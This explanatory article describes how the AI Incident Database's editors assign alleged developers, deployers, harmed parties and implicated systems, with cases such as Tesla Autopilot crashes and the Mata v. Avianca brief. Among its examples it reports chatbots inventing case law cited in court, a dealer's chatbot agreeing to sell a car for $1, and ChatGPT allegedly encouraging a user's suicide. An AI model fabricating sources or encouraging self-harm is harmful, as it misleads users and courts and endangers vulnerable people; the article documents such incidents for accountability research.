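# How the AI Incident Database Names Alleged Developers, Deployers and Harmed Parties

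## The database and the origin of its entity records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Its records include robotaxi crashes, mistaken arrests, deepfake scams and court filings with invented citations. In each record, the editors name who allegedly built the system, who allegedly deployed it and who was allegedly harmed. Each named party, such as Tesla or OpenAI, also has its own page listing the incidents in which editors have named it.

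The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, opened the database to the public in November 2020. It was modeled on the shared records of accidents and flaws long kept in aviation and computer security. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit that exists to advance the database, now runs it. The database's *About* page lists two incident editors: Sean McGregor, the machine learning researcher who launched the project and is now its executive director, and Daniel Atherton, its lead editor. Several of the engineers work for the Digital Safety Research Institute, which became a partner in February 2024. Anyone may submit a report, but a few people do most of the work. The site's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former editor.

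The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported that it held more than 300 incidents in November 2022, based on more than 2,000 reports. The newest record on the database's homepage was Incident 1697 on 21 September 2026, and by about 11 November the database had reached Incident 1814. These are serial numbers, and editors retire one when two records turn out to describe the same event, as the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains. The true total is therefore probably a little lower than the latest number.

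Nearly everything in the archive comes from material that others have already published. In 2022 most reports came from the popular press. The archive also contains court documents and official statements. Recent additions include a bulletin of rulings from Colombia's Supreme Court and a California district attorney's press release. Companies generally have no legal duty to report AI incidents, so a failure that stays inside a company does not appear in the database. The AIID's editors acknowledge that they usually have no independent way to check what happened.

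Which incidents enter the database also depends on what the editors choose to read. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that 148 new incidents were added between May and July 2026, at least fifteen of which concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-manipulated media around an election there, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backwards through older coverage. Atherton warns against treating such a cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company.

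### Reports and incidents

In the AIID, a *report* is a source document, such as a news article, court filing or regulator's notice. It keeps its own title, author and date. An *incident* is the editors' record of an event, with a number, a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. One incident can have many reports.

*User Story Spotlights* (Schwartz, 2022), a post on the AIID's blog, illustrates the difference between incidents and reports with a fatal crash in Utah. In July 2022 a Tesla Model 3 ran into the back of a motorcycle on Interstate 15 and killed the rider. The post's diagram shows three reports of the crash. The local station ABC4 covered the death on 23 July. The Verge mentioned a federal investigation in its story on 27 July, and on 4 August AP News reported that the investigating agency was looking into Tesla crashes that had killed two motorcyclists. All three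 reports belong to a single incident, so the crash adds one incident to Tesla's record however many outlets wrote about it.

Even in this simple case, the editors had to make decisions. The AP story was about two deaths, but the incident covers only the one in Utah. The headlines also attributed the killing to different parties, though neither wording is obviously wrong. The Verge's headline attributed it to a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, while the AIID's title attributed it to the car, "on Autopilot".

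Under the current rule, a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the same event belongs with the existing incident. Older records sometimes combine separate events. An undated test copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 20* is titled "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes" and has 22 reports attached. According to its description, the crashes were unrelated to one another. Another Tesla incident covers only a single collision in Utah.

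Some reports also have no associated incident. By late 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces were using at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held them back because they did not yet know of a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. McGregor and colleagues considered whether the system's mere existence harmed people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But they noted that human guards might impose the same harms without the software, and an incident is supposed to be something that would not have happened without AI. They therefore introduced a second category, the *issue*, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. Entity pages list incidents by role, so a report filed only as an issue adds no incident to a developer's or deployer's page.

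### From a taxonomy to entity pages

At its launch, the AIID was mainly a tool for searching text. *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced it, gives the examples of an engineer who learns from Incident 36, in which a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her picture on the side of a bus, and researchers who search for "policing" and find 14 incidents. Both are searches by subject. A user looking for every incident involving one company could search for its name, but the results would mix articles about the company's own systems with articles that mentioned it in passing.

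The AIID first recorded party names as structured data through a taxonomy, a fixed set of labels that a classifier applies to each incident. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, supplied the first taxonomy, which the AIID introduced in July 2021. Most of its labels described the event, including how severe the harm was, the sector it occurred in, and what the AI system did. Three labels concerned the parties. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of AI incident collections, lists them as the system developer, the named entities, and the party responsible for the AI system. Because these labels were part of the taxonomy, an incident that CSET's classifiers had not reached had no party names outside the text of its reports.

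The record for Incident 20 labels Tesla "System Developer" and also "Technology Purveyor", apparently the site's name for the responsible party, but its "Named Entities" field lists Tesla, Joshua Brown, Wei Huang, Nicolas Ciarlone and Elaine Herzberg without distinguishing their roles. Brown and Huang died in Teslas. An Uber test car killed Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Tesla had no part in her death, but some of the attached articles discuss the Uber crash alongside Tesla's.

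The same page also has a newer line that begins with "Alleged" and gives each name a role. It lists Tesla as the developer and deployer of a system that harmed "Motorists". That group replaces the individual victims, and Herzberg is no longer named.

Lines of this kind became possible in 2022, when Lam added a title, a description and the alleged developers, deployers and harmed parties to every incident in the database. Titles were the more pressing need because the AIID had until then collected individual reports and grouped them afterwards, so people who wanted to discuss an incident had no agreed name for it. Schwartz also hoped the summaries would move readers past sensational headlines to a consensus view of events.

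César Varela, a software engineer on the project, then used Lam's new data to build pages that group incidents by party. The AIID announced both pieces of work in a blog post on 30 September 2022. The post suggests that a company's page is mainly for the company itself. It describes the purpose of the entity pages from the point of view of someone at an organization who wants to see the incidents associated with it to develop a program that reduces their effects.

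That purpose is modest and sensible, but the pages were public from the start, and Schwartz also described them as showing visitors the "incidents generated and responded to by various companies". "Generated" is much stronger than "alleged", the word the same post uses for the parties Lam had added. An internal safety team can tolerate the loose wording because it can check each incident against what it knows, which an outside reader usually can't do.

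More features followed within weeks. *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* (McGregor, 2022), a letter to subscribers dated 12 December 2022, announced that the site now tagged the alleged parties to every incident and listed them in a sortable table. Readers could subscribe to news about a particular entity, and entities could submit responses to incidents involving them.

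People continued to do the tagging by hand. In April 2025, Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, three students at George Washington University, described editors sifting through thousands of news articles to identify the parties involved. In *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation*, they tried to automate part of the job. They turned each entity's name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, used an algorithm to sort the names into 100 groups, and drew a network linking developers, deployers and alleged victims. They still had to label the groups themselves, and they concluded that the method needed better tuning for incident data.

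### The four fields

An incident record now has four fields for parties and technology:

- **Alleged developer:** who built, trained or supplied the AI system.
- **Alleged deployer:** who chose, operated, authorized or intentionally used it in the event.
- **Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties:** the people, groups, institutions or interests that suffered the harm or narrowly escaped it.
- **Implicated systems:** the products, models or types of technology involved.

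The first three fields date from Lam's work in 2022. The fourth, for implicated systems, is harder to date, but the AI Incident Database probably added it between December 2022 and October 2026. Neither the September 2022 announcement nor McGregor's December letter mentions it. The students' post of April 2025 also mentions only developers, deployers and victims, but that is weak evidence, since the students were mapping relations between parties and had little reason to discuss products. An undated test copy of the database's *Unknown deepfake technology* page has a heading for implicated systems, with Incident 1048 beneath it. By October 2026 the field was established enough for the editors to have a separate rule about older records that lack it.

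### The October 2026 guide

Atherton and McGregor published Version 2 of the editors' guide on 1 October 2026. They used generative AI tools for research, drafting and consistency checks, and they state that they reviewed the text and remain responsible for its judgments. Their version history gives no date for Version 1, but it existed by May 2023, when a post listed on the AI Incident Database's *Blog* pointed prospective editors to it. Atherton and McGregor summarize Version 1 as covering incidents, issues, variants (near-repeats of a known incident), the intake of reports and basic standards, but they don't mention entities. For much of the time since 2022, editors therefore probably named companies in these fields without a detailed public standard, although Version 2 also writes down habits they had already formed.

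The guide's rules for entity records start from the fact that all four fields draw on one shared registry. OpenAI, ChatGPT, a court and "law firms" can each be an entry in it, and an entry acquires a role only when an editor places it in a field. An editor can therefore easily put a product in the developer field by mistake, and the software will accept it. Under version 2, editors should move such products to implicated systems and tag the company behind them separately. They should also use a single standard name for each real-world party. The new version sets conditions for merging duplicate entries and adds new group labels. Tags built on "Unknown", like the deepfake page's, are now a high priority for removal where they convey nothing useful.

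These rules apply by default to new incidents and to those under active revision. Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of older records to have a defined scope and a recoverable log of changes, and an editor who opens an old incident for an unrelated reason does not have to research the systems missing from it. Records from different years therefore follow different conventions, though some old ones already have new labels. For example, Version 2 lists "Enterprise AI systems" as an addition to the vocabulary, and the AI Incident Database's page for that term includes Incident 37, about an experimental Amazon hiring tool that allegedly favored men. Amazon reportedly developed the tool between 2014 and 2017.

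## How editors decide who is named in each role

### The causal test

Before naming anyone, an editor has to decide whether AI made a difference to the event. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event is not an AI incident. They give the example of a company whose AI program exposed employee data because of conventional access controls. This event is out of scope because AI was the purpose of the program but did not cause the leak.

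The system does not have to be the main cause. An editor can count a wrong output, a missed detection or an action someone had authorized the system to take. Misuse counts too, so a voice-cloning tool that works as designed can pass the test if a scammer relied on it.

The answer can depend on disputed facts. In December 2021 a Tesla Model 3 taxi crashed in Paris, killing one person and injuring about twenty. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 211* and summarizes its tags as "Alleged: Tesla developed an AI system deployed by Taxis G7, which harmed Pedestrians." In the seven attached reports, all from 2021, the driver's lawyer says that the car accelerated on its own and that its brakes failed, while Tesla tells the French government that nothing points to a technical fault. According to one report, it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. If the driver pressed the wrong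 pedal, the same crash could have happened in an ordinary car, and the incident would fail the test.

French investigators later offered another explanation. According to the OECD's *Tesla urged to revise emergency braking AI after fatal 2021 Paris crash* (2024), a machine-written news summary, the car's automatic emergency braking activated with no obstacle ahead, which prompted the driver to press the accelerator. The taxi then hit a cyclist at 118 km/h. On this account the incident qualifies, because without the false alarm the driver would probably not have pressed the pedal. The Tesla tag is therefore probably justified, but the reason is missing from the AIID's record, whose description still attributes the crash to "sudden unintended acceleration" and braking issues.

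The test concerns something that did not happen, and sometimes nobody can answer it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) distinguish facts that editors cannot get because a company holds them from facts that are lost to everyone, for instance because the system's logs were incomplete or destroyed. Compulsory reporting could reveal what companies hold but would not recover lost logs. Paeth and colleagues do not think this should discourage anyone from collecting incidents, since aviation and cybersecurity have similar gaps. They acknowledge that the AIID's core editing method doesn't explicitly address the uncertainty, and they leave that to taxonomies that others apply afterwards, such as one that marks each technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential". That taxonomy covered 188 of more than 750 incidents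 when they wrote.

Version 2 of the guide adds a template for an optional note stating that AI involvement is a particular source's claim, or that nobody has publicly identified the model. But the guide provides no confidence marker for the role fields, so Tesla's tag in Incident 211 looks the same as its tag in a crash for which a jury held the company partly responsible.

### Developers and deployers

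Once an event passes the test, the editor assigns the roles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a Cambridge study of the database, quotes the definitions that the editors' guide used before Version 2.

| Role | Older guide, as quoted in 2025 | Version 2, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | "responsible for producing either the parts or the whole intelligent system" | "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology |
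| Deployer | "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world" | "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system |

The developer definition has changed little, although "supplied" now clearly covers a vendor that sells a system someone else built. The change to "deployer" matters more, because the older wording required an editor to judge who was responsible for a system in use, which is partly a legal and moral question. Version 2 lists actions instead. The last, "intentionally used", covers a scammer who clones a voice, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and a driver who switches on Autopilot.

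Editors were already tagging such people before October 2026, so the new definition mostly describes what they already did. A July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *Unknown* page lists "Scammers" as the deployer in an incident where an Arizona mother received a fake ransom call in her daughter's voice.

The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued an airline, and his lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* lists OpenAI as developer and the lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, as deployers. It also lists both lawyers and Mata as harmed parties.

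Editors list OpenAI in the developer field because Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT, which OpenAI built. The field requires nothing more, so editors don't have to show that OpenAI was negligent or that the lawyers' reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. The invented cases pass the causal test because they reached a court. If a colleague had caught them in a private draft, Atherton and McGregor would normally treat the episode as a product error.

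OpenAI also runs ChatGPT, so it arguably "operated" the system and belongs in the deployer field as well. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer in Incident 1375, which concerns a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account over violent chats but did not alert the police before the attack. Editors may have treated the two cases differently because the complaint in Incident 1375 is about how OpenAI ran its service, while the complaint in *Mata* is about what two lawyers did with it. That distinction would be sensible, but Version 2 does not state it, and editors could easily apply it differently.

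Tesla's role also varies. On the AI Incident Database's *Tesla drivers* page, Tesla is both developer and deployer in two older incidents, one about complaints of sudden braking and the other about a recall of its Full Self-Driving software. In a record of a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla is only the developer, and the editors name the driver, who admitted being distracted, as the deployer. In 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which Tesla disputed. The database's fields show each party's role but not its share of the blame.

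Incident 638 lists one man as both deployer and harmed party. Hans von Ohain, a Tesla employee, died in May 2022 when his Model 3 left a mountain road in Colorado and hit a tree. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 638*, a Spanish-language copy of the record, lists Tesla as developer and von Ohain as deployer. The harmed parties are von Ohain and his passenger, Erik Rossiter, who survived.

This makes sense under the new definition if von Ohain had Full Self-Driving switched on, as Rossiter says he did. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car did not have the software. Several of the 17 attached reports also discuss von Ohain's drinking, and one says he was at three times the legal limit. Alcohol would not by itself remove the incident from the database, since AI need not be the main cause. Musk's denial is a bigger problem because, if it is right, there was no such system to deploy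 and the incident fails the causal test. The editors kept the incident and attached two articles about the denial as responses. The description on the AI Incident Database's *Hans von Ohain* page says he was "allegedly using" the feature, but states without qualification that the car "failed to navigate mountain curves".

"Deployer" in such a record means only that the person used the system, not that they had any say over how it worked or how safe it was. The same is true of Incident 1259, in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a 23-year-old Texan's suicide. The AI Incident Database lists the user who died as both deployer and harmed party. Most readers would not guess this meaning, because the word ordinarily suggests a business putting a product into service.

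Incident 211 is closer to that ordinary meaning. G7, the taxi company, had 37 Model 3s in its fleet and suspended them after the crash. But the driver was off duty, reportedly taking his family to a restaurant, and the record doesn't list him. Under Version 2, an editor could reasonably add "Drivers" beside G7, because the driver was operating the car.

### Class tags and unknown parties

Atherton and McGregor want editors to use both a proper name and a class tag wherever the sources support them. The name makes a record precise, and the tag lets researchers compare it with others. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo is paired with "Automated driving system developers", and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with "Law firms". The class has to describe what the party did in the incident. Google's work on language models does not justify adding "Large language model developers" when scammers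 only imitate a Google login page.

Class tags are meant to solve a problem that Richards and colleagues had with narrow labels in the harmed-party field. Many labels were as specific as the name of a single newspaper, so they had to review all 962 incidents and sort the victims into eight broad groups of their own, including users, employees and organizations.

Editors can also list too many classes. In October 2026 a Tesla struck a pedestrian in Vallejo, California. At least one other vehicle reportedly then hit the pedestrian, who died. The Tesla's driver reportedly told police that Full Self-Driving was on. The record doesn't name the driver but uses five classes for the deployer: "Tesla drivers", "Drivers", "Motorists", "Road users" and "Automated driving system deployers". The first four overlap heavily. The last fits the guide poorly, because Atherton and McGregor reserve "automated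 driving" for systems that do the driving themselves and use "driver assistance" where a human must supervise. The record's description calls Full Self-Driving "a supervised driver-assistance system".

When the sources do not identify a party, editors may not guess. Atherton and McGregor forbid inferring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from a law firm's clients, from a system's visual style or from its market share. Editors may not tag OpenAI just because ChatGPT might be the most likely source of an invented citation. Some older records would not meet this standard. Incident 680 concerns CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that used AI to rewrite news stories. Its description says only that the models were "possibly developed by OpenAI", yet the developer field contains ChatGPT.

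Editors should now enter a role that the evidence supports instead of "Unknown", or leave the name blank if even the role is uncertain. This works well for deployers, since readers learn something about what happened from a name like "Scammers". It also preserves distinctions that researchers may otherwise discard, as when Richards and colleagues counted a deployer tagged "unknown-hacker" as unknown. It helps less for developers, because "Generative AI developers" adds almost nothing to a record that already lists a generative AI system.

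The old *Unknown* page shows why the editors want to retire the label. One harmed party listed there is a person arrested in New York after a detective, lacking a clear picture of a thief, ran a facial recognition search on a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson. That victim exists, but nobody has identified them. The same label covers Incident 41, in which it is hard to say who, if anyone, was harmed. MIT researchers trained an image-captioning system on disturbing Reddit posts, and it produced violent captions.

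Sometimes an incident's description includes names that are missing from its developer and deployer fields. Incident 628 concerns robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. According to its description, investigators determined that the political consultant Steve Kramer had hired Paul Carpenter to create the fake audio, and that a company called Life Corporation distributed it. In July 2026, the database still listed both the developer and the deployer as "Unknown".

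The label "none" raises a different problem, which is whether the event belongs among the incidents. On the AI Incident Database's *none* page, "none" is the developer in an incident about advertising firms that claimed to use AI but actually used keyword lists. It is also the deployer of Taser-armed drones that their maker had only proposed, and the harmed party when a Boston Dynamics robot fell off a stage. Each empty role raises doubt because Version 2 requires an AI system, an actual event and some harm or near harm. Replacing "none" with a blank would tidy the list of entities but not resolve that doubt. Editors have already downgraded another incident on the page, a healthcare company's test of GPT-3, to an issue.

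### Harmed parties

For victims, editors identify the class first and the name second. They should choose the narrowest class that fits. If a hiring tool rejects women, "Women job applicants" is better than "Women", which is too broad, or a label for women applying to one team at one company, which is too narrow. Incident 211 doesn't meet this standard because its only listed harmed party is "Pedestrians", and the person who died was a cyclist.

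The field also covers people who narrowly escaped harm, as long as something outside the system prevented it. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power has caused a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, that usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked as designed.

Atherton and McGregor favor anonymity when a victim's identity adds nothing to the record. Editors should list an elderly scam victim named in a local news story only as one of the "elderly scam victims". They should list a politician targeted by a deepfake by name, along with "public officials". Naming may also be right when someone goes public as a plaintiff, whistleblower or campaigner. Editors should consult the detailed rules before naming a child or a vulnerable person.

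These rules leave room for judgment, and existing records often name people who would now have a good claim to anonymity. One tag combines "child" with the first name of a boy whose finger was broken by a chess-playing robot in Russia. Another gives the full name of a teenager who was misidentified as a banned customer by a skating rink's cameras. Newer records also name such people. The description of the Vallejo crash identifies the dead pedestrian only by age, but the harmed-party field includes a full name.

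Mata is a harder case. He brought a lawsuit, but it was about a serving cart, and he became part of an AI incident because of what his lawyers filed. The AI Incident Database's *Roberto Mata* page presents him as someone harmed by AI. Removing the tag would do little for his privacy, since his name is in the title of the case and in many of the 58 attached reports. Such a page could affect the privacy of someone who appeared in one local article much more.

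A harmed party can also be abstract. The guide's vocabulary includes "Privacy", "Environmental quality", "Information integrity" and "Epistemic integrity". Editors may use "Epistemic integrity" when an incident seriously weakens the ability of a particular audience, institution or process to find out what is true. "Information integrity" is narrower and concerns the accuracy or completeness of a particular body of information, such as a set of records.

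The *Large language model developers* page lists "Epistemic integrity" as a harmed party in two different incidents. In Incident 1145, lawyers for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, filed a brief with nearly 30 defective or invented citations. In Incident 1118, North Korean workers reportedly used AI-generated identities to get remote jobs at Western companies. Both involve deception, and in both an institution had trouble telling what was real. But nearly every deepfake, scam or false citation could qualify on that reasoning. The *Mata* filing (Incident 541) was much like the Lindell one, but its entry lists only three people as harmed parties. A search for harms to "Epistemic integrity" will therefore return only some of the incidents involving invented citations.

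### Implicated systems and misplaced products

The last field records the technology, again with a specific name and a class where the evidence allows. Editors list ChatGPT with "Large language models" and "Chatbots", for example. They should not take a vendor's description at face value. A product counts as an "AI agent system" only if it carried out consequential tasks in several steps, using tools or permissions it had been given. A social media platform that only carried a deepfake also belongs in this field. Editors name the platform as a deployer only if it operated the relevant AI itself.

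ChatGPT is a product, so it should appear only here. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page, in a copy made after Version 2 came out, lists it in all four fields:

- **Developer:** in Incident 615, a Colorado lawyer filed a motion with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Editors tagged OpenAI as developer in the very similar Incident 541.
- **Deployer:** in Incident 622, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, agreed to sell a customer a Tahoe for $1. The dealer had chosen to put the chatbot on its site.
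- **Harmed party:** in Incident 948, criminals imitated ChatGPT's subscription service to steal passwords and payment details. The people at risk were the customers they wrote to.
- **Implicated system:** in Incident 1487, a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University.

Other products have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4* page lists it as a deployer in an incident about users who got chatbots to act as a boyfriend. A reader looking for the responsible company may find only the name of its product. Atherton and McGregor rank such errors among the highest priorities for cleanup because they confuse the system with whoever built or used it.

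Editors also make the opposite mistake, putting companies and groups of developers in the systems field. They list "Large language model developers" as an implicated system in Incident 1375, and OpenAI as one in Incident 1783, a lawsuit over a 15-year-old boy's suicide in Lebanon. Judging by its number, they probably created the record for Incident 1783 in October 2026, after the new rules took effect.

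## What "alleged" means and what it leaves open

The AIID uses the word "alleged" in three places. It appears in the names of the party fields, such as "Alleged deployer of AI system", and in the definition of an incident, which Atherton and McGregor give as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The one-sentence summary of the tags on each incident page also begins with it.

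The AI Incident Database's *Incident 105* is a typical example. In August 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a pickup on a California freeway and killed a fifteen-year-old boy. The summary line reads "Alleged: Tesla developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed" the boy, his father and the "California public". The word "alleged" applies to several different claims. Nobody disputes that Tesla developed Autopilot. Whether Tesla also deployed it, with someone else at the wheel, depends on how the editors define the role. Whether Autopilot caused the death is a question for investigators and courts. Probably nobody alleged that the crash harmed the "California public", a category that an editor seems to have supplied.

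The line also doesn't identify who made the allegation. A reader has to open the attached reports to find out, and in this case there is only one, a 2021 New York Times article.

Other parts of the site omit "alleged". The title and description of Incident 105 state as fact that the car was on Autopilot. Entity pages, such as the *OpenAI* page, use headings like "Incidents involved as Developer" and "Incidents Harmed By". This is unfortunate because a reader may form an impression of a company from its page without opening any of the incidents.

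### The database's reasons

Atherton and McGregor explain that the database records public allegations of harm and doesn't try to settle every factual dispute. The practical reason, according to an editorial note at the top of the post by Muzaffar and colleagues, is that the AIID "usually has no access to ground truth data" and the journalism it relies on can be biased or inaccurate. Paeth and colleagues also list legal allegations among the database's sources, and a legal complaint presents only one side's case.

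Atherton and McGregor add that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. A tag therefore means only that an editor found enough support in public sources to assign the party that role in an event where AI reportedly contributed to harm.

These are good reasons for caution about what happened in a crash, but weaker ones for caution about who made the software, since companies usually announce that themselves. Atherton and McGregor also want editors to state clearly what the sources establish, and editors can't do that with a label that never changes.

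### The scale of wording

Editors have more freedom in titles. Atherton and McGregor match the wording to the state of the evidence:

| What the sources show | How to word the title |
| --- | --- |
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | Use "allegedly", "reportedly", "purportedly" or "was alleged to have" |
| An admission of the event, but not of wider wrongdoing | State the admitted event directly, but stay cautious about disputed causes or harm |
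| A formal finding of a violation by a regulator or court | State the finding directly and name the body where useful |
| A settlement without an admission | Keep describing the underlying wrongdoing as alleged |
| A dispute over whether something is authentic or AI-generated | Attribute the judgment, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |

The record of the fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, mostly follows this scale. Its description, on the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot* page, states the jury's finding against Tesla directly and adds that the claims concerned defective design and failure to warn. In the title, Autopilot is still only "reportedly" engaged. That may be too cautious, since the jury could hardly have blamed Autopilot's design if it thought Autopilot was off.

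A judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026. The OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes the ruling as "confirming the AI system's role in the harm". This goes further than the AIID's record, and probably too far, because a judge who upholds a verdict has not separately investigated the crash.

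Elsewhere, editors hedge claims that nobody disputes. The title of Incident 1375 says that OpenAI "Allegedly Did Not Alert" the Canadian police before the school shooting in British Columbia, but OpenAI said that it had not alerted them. Under the scale this is an admission, so the title should state it directly. The title of Incident 541, the *Mata* case, says that ChatGPT "Reportedly" produced false case law, although the court determined that the cases did not exist. Incident 443 has the opposite problem. Its title states as fact that people abused ChatGPT to develop malicious software, while its description says they "reportedly" did.

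A reader therefore can't learn much from whether a title contains a hedge. The title of Incident 688 is more useful than any of these because it begins "Scarlett Johansson Alleges", which identifies who is making the claim.

The role fields have no scale like the one for titles. An editor can take "allegedly" out of a title after a confession or a verdict, but the role field still lists OpenAI as the "alleged" developer of ChatGPT. The scale for titles covers an official finding that someone committed a violation, but not a finding that they didn't.

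### Three disputed records

Incident 525 concerns Justine Hsu, who sued Tesla in 2020, saying that her Model S had swerved into a curb while on Autopilot and that the airbag had fractured her jaw and knocked out teeth. She sought more than $3 million. According to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database, Tesla denied liability and said that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 a California jury awarded her nothing. Capelouto (2023), in *Jury sides with Tesla in Autopilot crash case*, wrote that the jury found that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed to perform safely.

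The AI Incident Database's *Incident 525* mentions the verdict in its description, but the summary line still reads "Alleged: Tesla developed an AI system deployed by , which harmed Justine Hsu." The gap after "deployed by" is an empty deployer field, which suggests that software assembles these sentences. Under Version 2, Hsu would probably be listed as the deployer, since she chose to use Autopilot.

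"Alleged" normally suggests that a claim is still unresolved, but a jury had heard the main claim in this case and rejected it, and the summary line doesn't show that. The verdict doesn't make the line false. The jury considered whether the car and its airbag had performed safely, and a system can do what its maker intended and still be one of the causes of an injury. The verdict also doesn't bind courts in other cases, as a second Reuters report in the AI Incident Database notes.

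The title is also a problem because it describes the car as being in "Self-Driving Mode", whereas one juror told Reuters that Tesla had never claimed Autopilot could drive by itself.

The basic facts of Incident 1552 were still in dispute when the editors wrote the record. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at high speed, killing Martha Avila, who was standing inside. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that he was using Tesla's automated driving technology. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI and software, replied on X that Butler "manually overrode self-driving" and that the car reached 73 miles per hour, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Federal regulators opened a special investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it was not clear what role,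 if any, the technology had played.

The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1552* is admirably careful, stating only that the driver "Reportedly Said" that driver-assistance mode was engaged. The attached New York Times headline cites officials for the claim that Autopilot was in use, but the editors attributed the claim to the driver, who made it. The description also gives Tesla's account.

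The summary line is much less careful. It uses "alleged" to introduce the claim that Tesla developed a system, that Butler deployed it, and that it "harmed" Avila. Nobody quoted in the record has made that claim. Butler reportedly said that the system was on, which is different from saying that it caused the crash.

Tesla's account also affects whether the record belongs in the database. If Butler pressed the accelerator to the floor and overrode the system, the event would probably fail the causal test, unless the system had first done something that prompted Butler to press the pedal, as in the Paris taxi crash. Tesla has an interest in which account is accepted, so it makes sense for the editors to report its claim without adopting it.

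OpenAI disputes its responsibility in Incident 1487, which concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS, she claims that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that someone would learn when police might need to investigate a planned attack. Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation, saying that prosecutors would bring murder charges against a person who had given the same answers. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime".

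The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487* (2026) includes OpenAI's denial. The summary line names OpenAI as the developer, and both OpenAI and the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, as deployers. OpenAI doesn't deny making or running ChatGPT, so its denial is not a reason to remove its name from either field. The denial comes closer to disputing the words "which harmed."

The wording matters more for Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. The summary line links Ikner to the use of a system that "harmed" the people killed, though no court had decided the criminal case when the editors wrote the line. It uses "alleged" both for that accusation and for the undisputed fact that OpenAI built ChatGPT.

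### Whether the word protects anyone

Atherton and McGregor justify cautious wording as more accurate and don't mention legal risk. "Alleged" would give a publisher only limited legal protection anyway. In American defamation law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of case law that courts often follow, sets out this rule. Adding "allegedly" doesn't avoid the rule, because otherwise a newspaper could safely print any rumor by attributing it to someone else.

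The most relevant exception is the fair-report privilege, which protects a fair and accurate account of an official proceeding even if the allegations in it turn out to be false. California's Civil Code has a version that covers reports in a "public journal", and a court might have to decide whether the AIID is one. The privilege makes "a lawsuit alleges" safer than a bare "allegedly", because the wording ties the claim to a proceeding. In Incident 1487, the editors could more easily defend a claim taken from the court complaint than one a lawyer made only to reporters.

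Public figures suing for defamation must also prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, under a line of Supreme Court cases that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Tesla and OpenAI would probably count as public figures in a dispute about the safety of their products. Including Tesla's denial in Incident 1552 would also make recklessness harder to prove. A private person can often win by proving negligence, so editors have more legal reason to be careful about naming a driver in the deployer field than about naming the carmaker in the developer field.

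The site's terms of use add little. The AI Incident Database's *利用規約*, a Japanese translation of the terms that took effect on 7 August 2025, forbids users from posting defamatory material and does not guarantee that their posts are true. The English terms take precedence. The Responsible AI Collaborative may review, edit or delete posts but accepts no duty to do so, and it caps its liability at $100. The terms bind people who use the site, so a company that has never used it has not agreed to the cap.

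Disclaimers about users' posts are also less helpful for titles, descriptions and tags, because the AIID's editors write or standardize them. Similarly, Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for what other people post, but not for what the websites write themselves.

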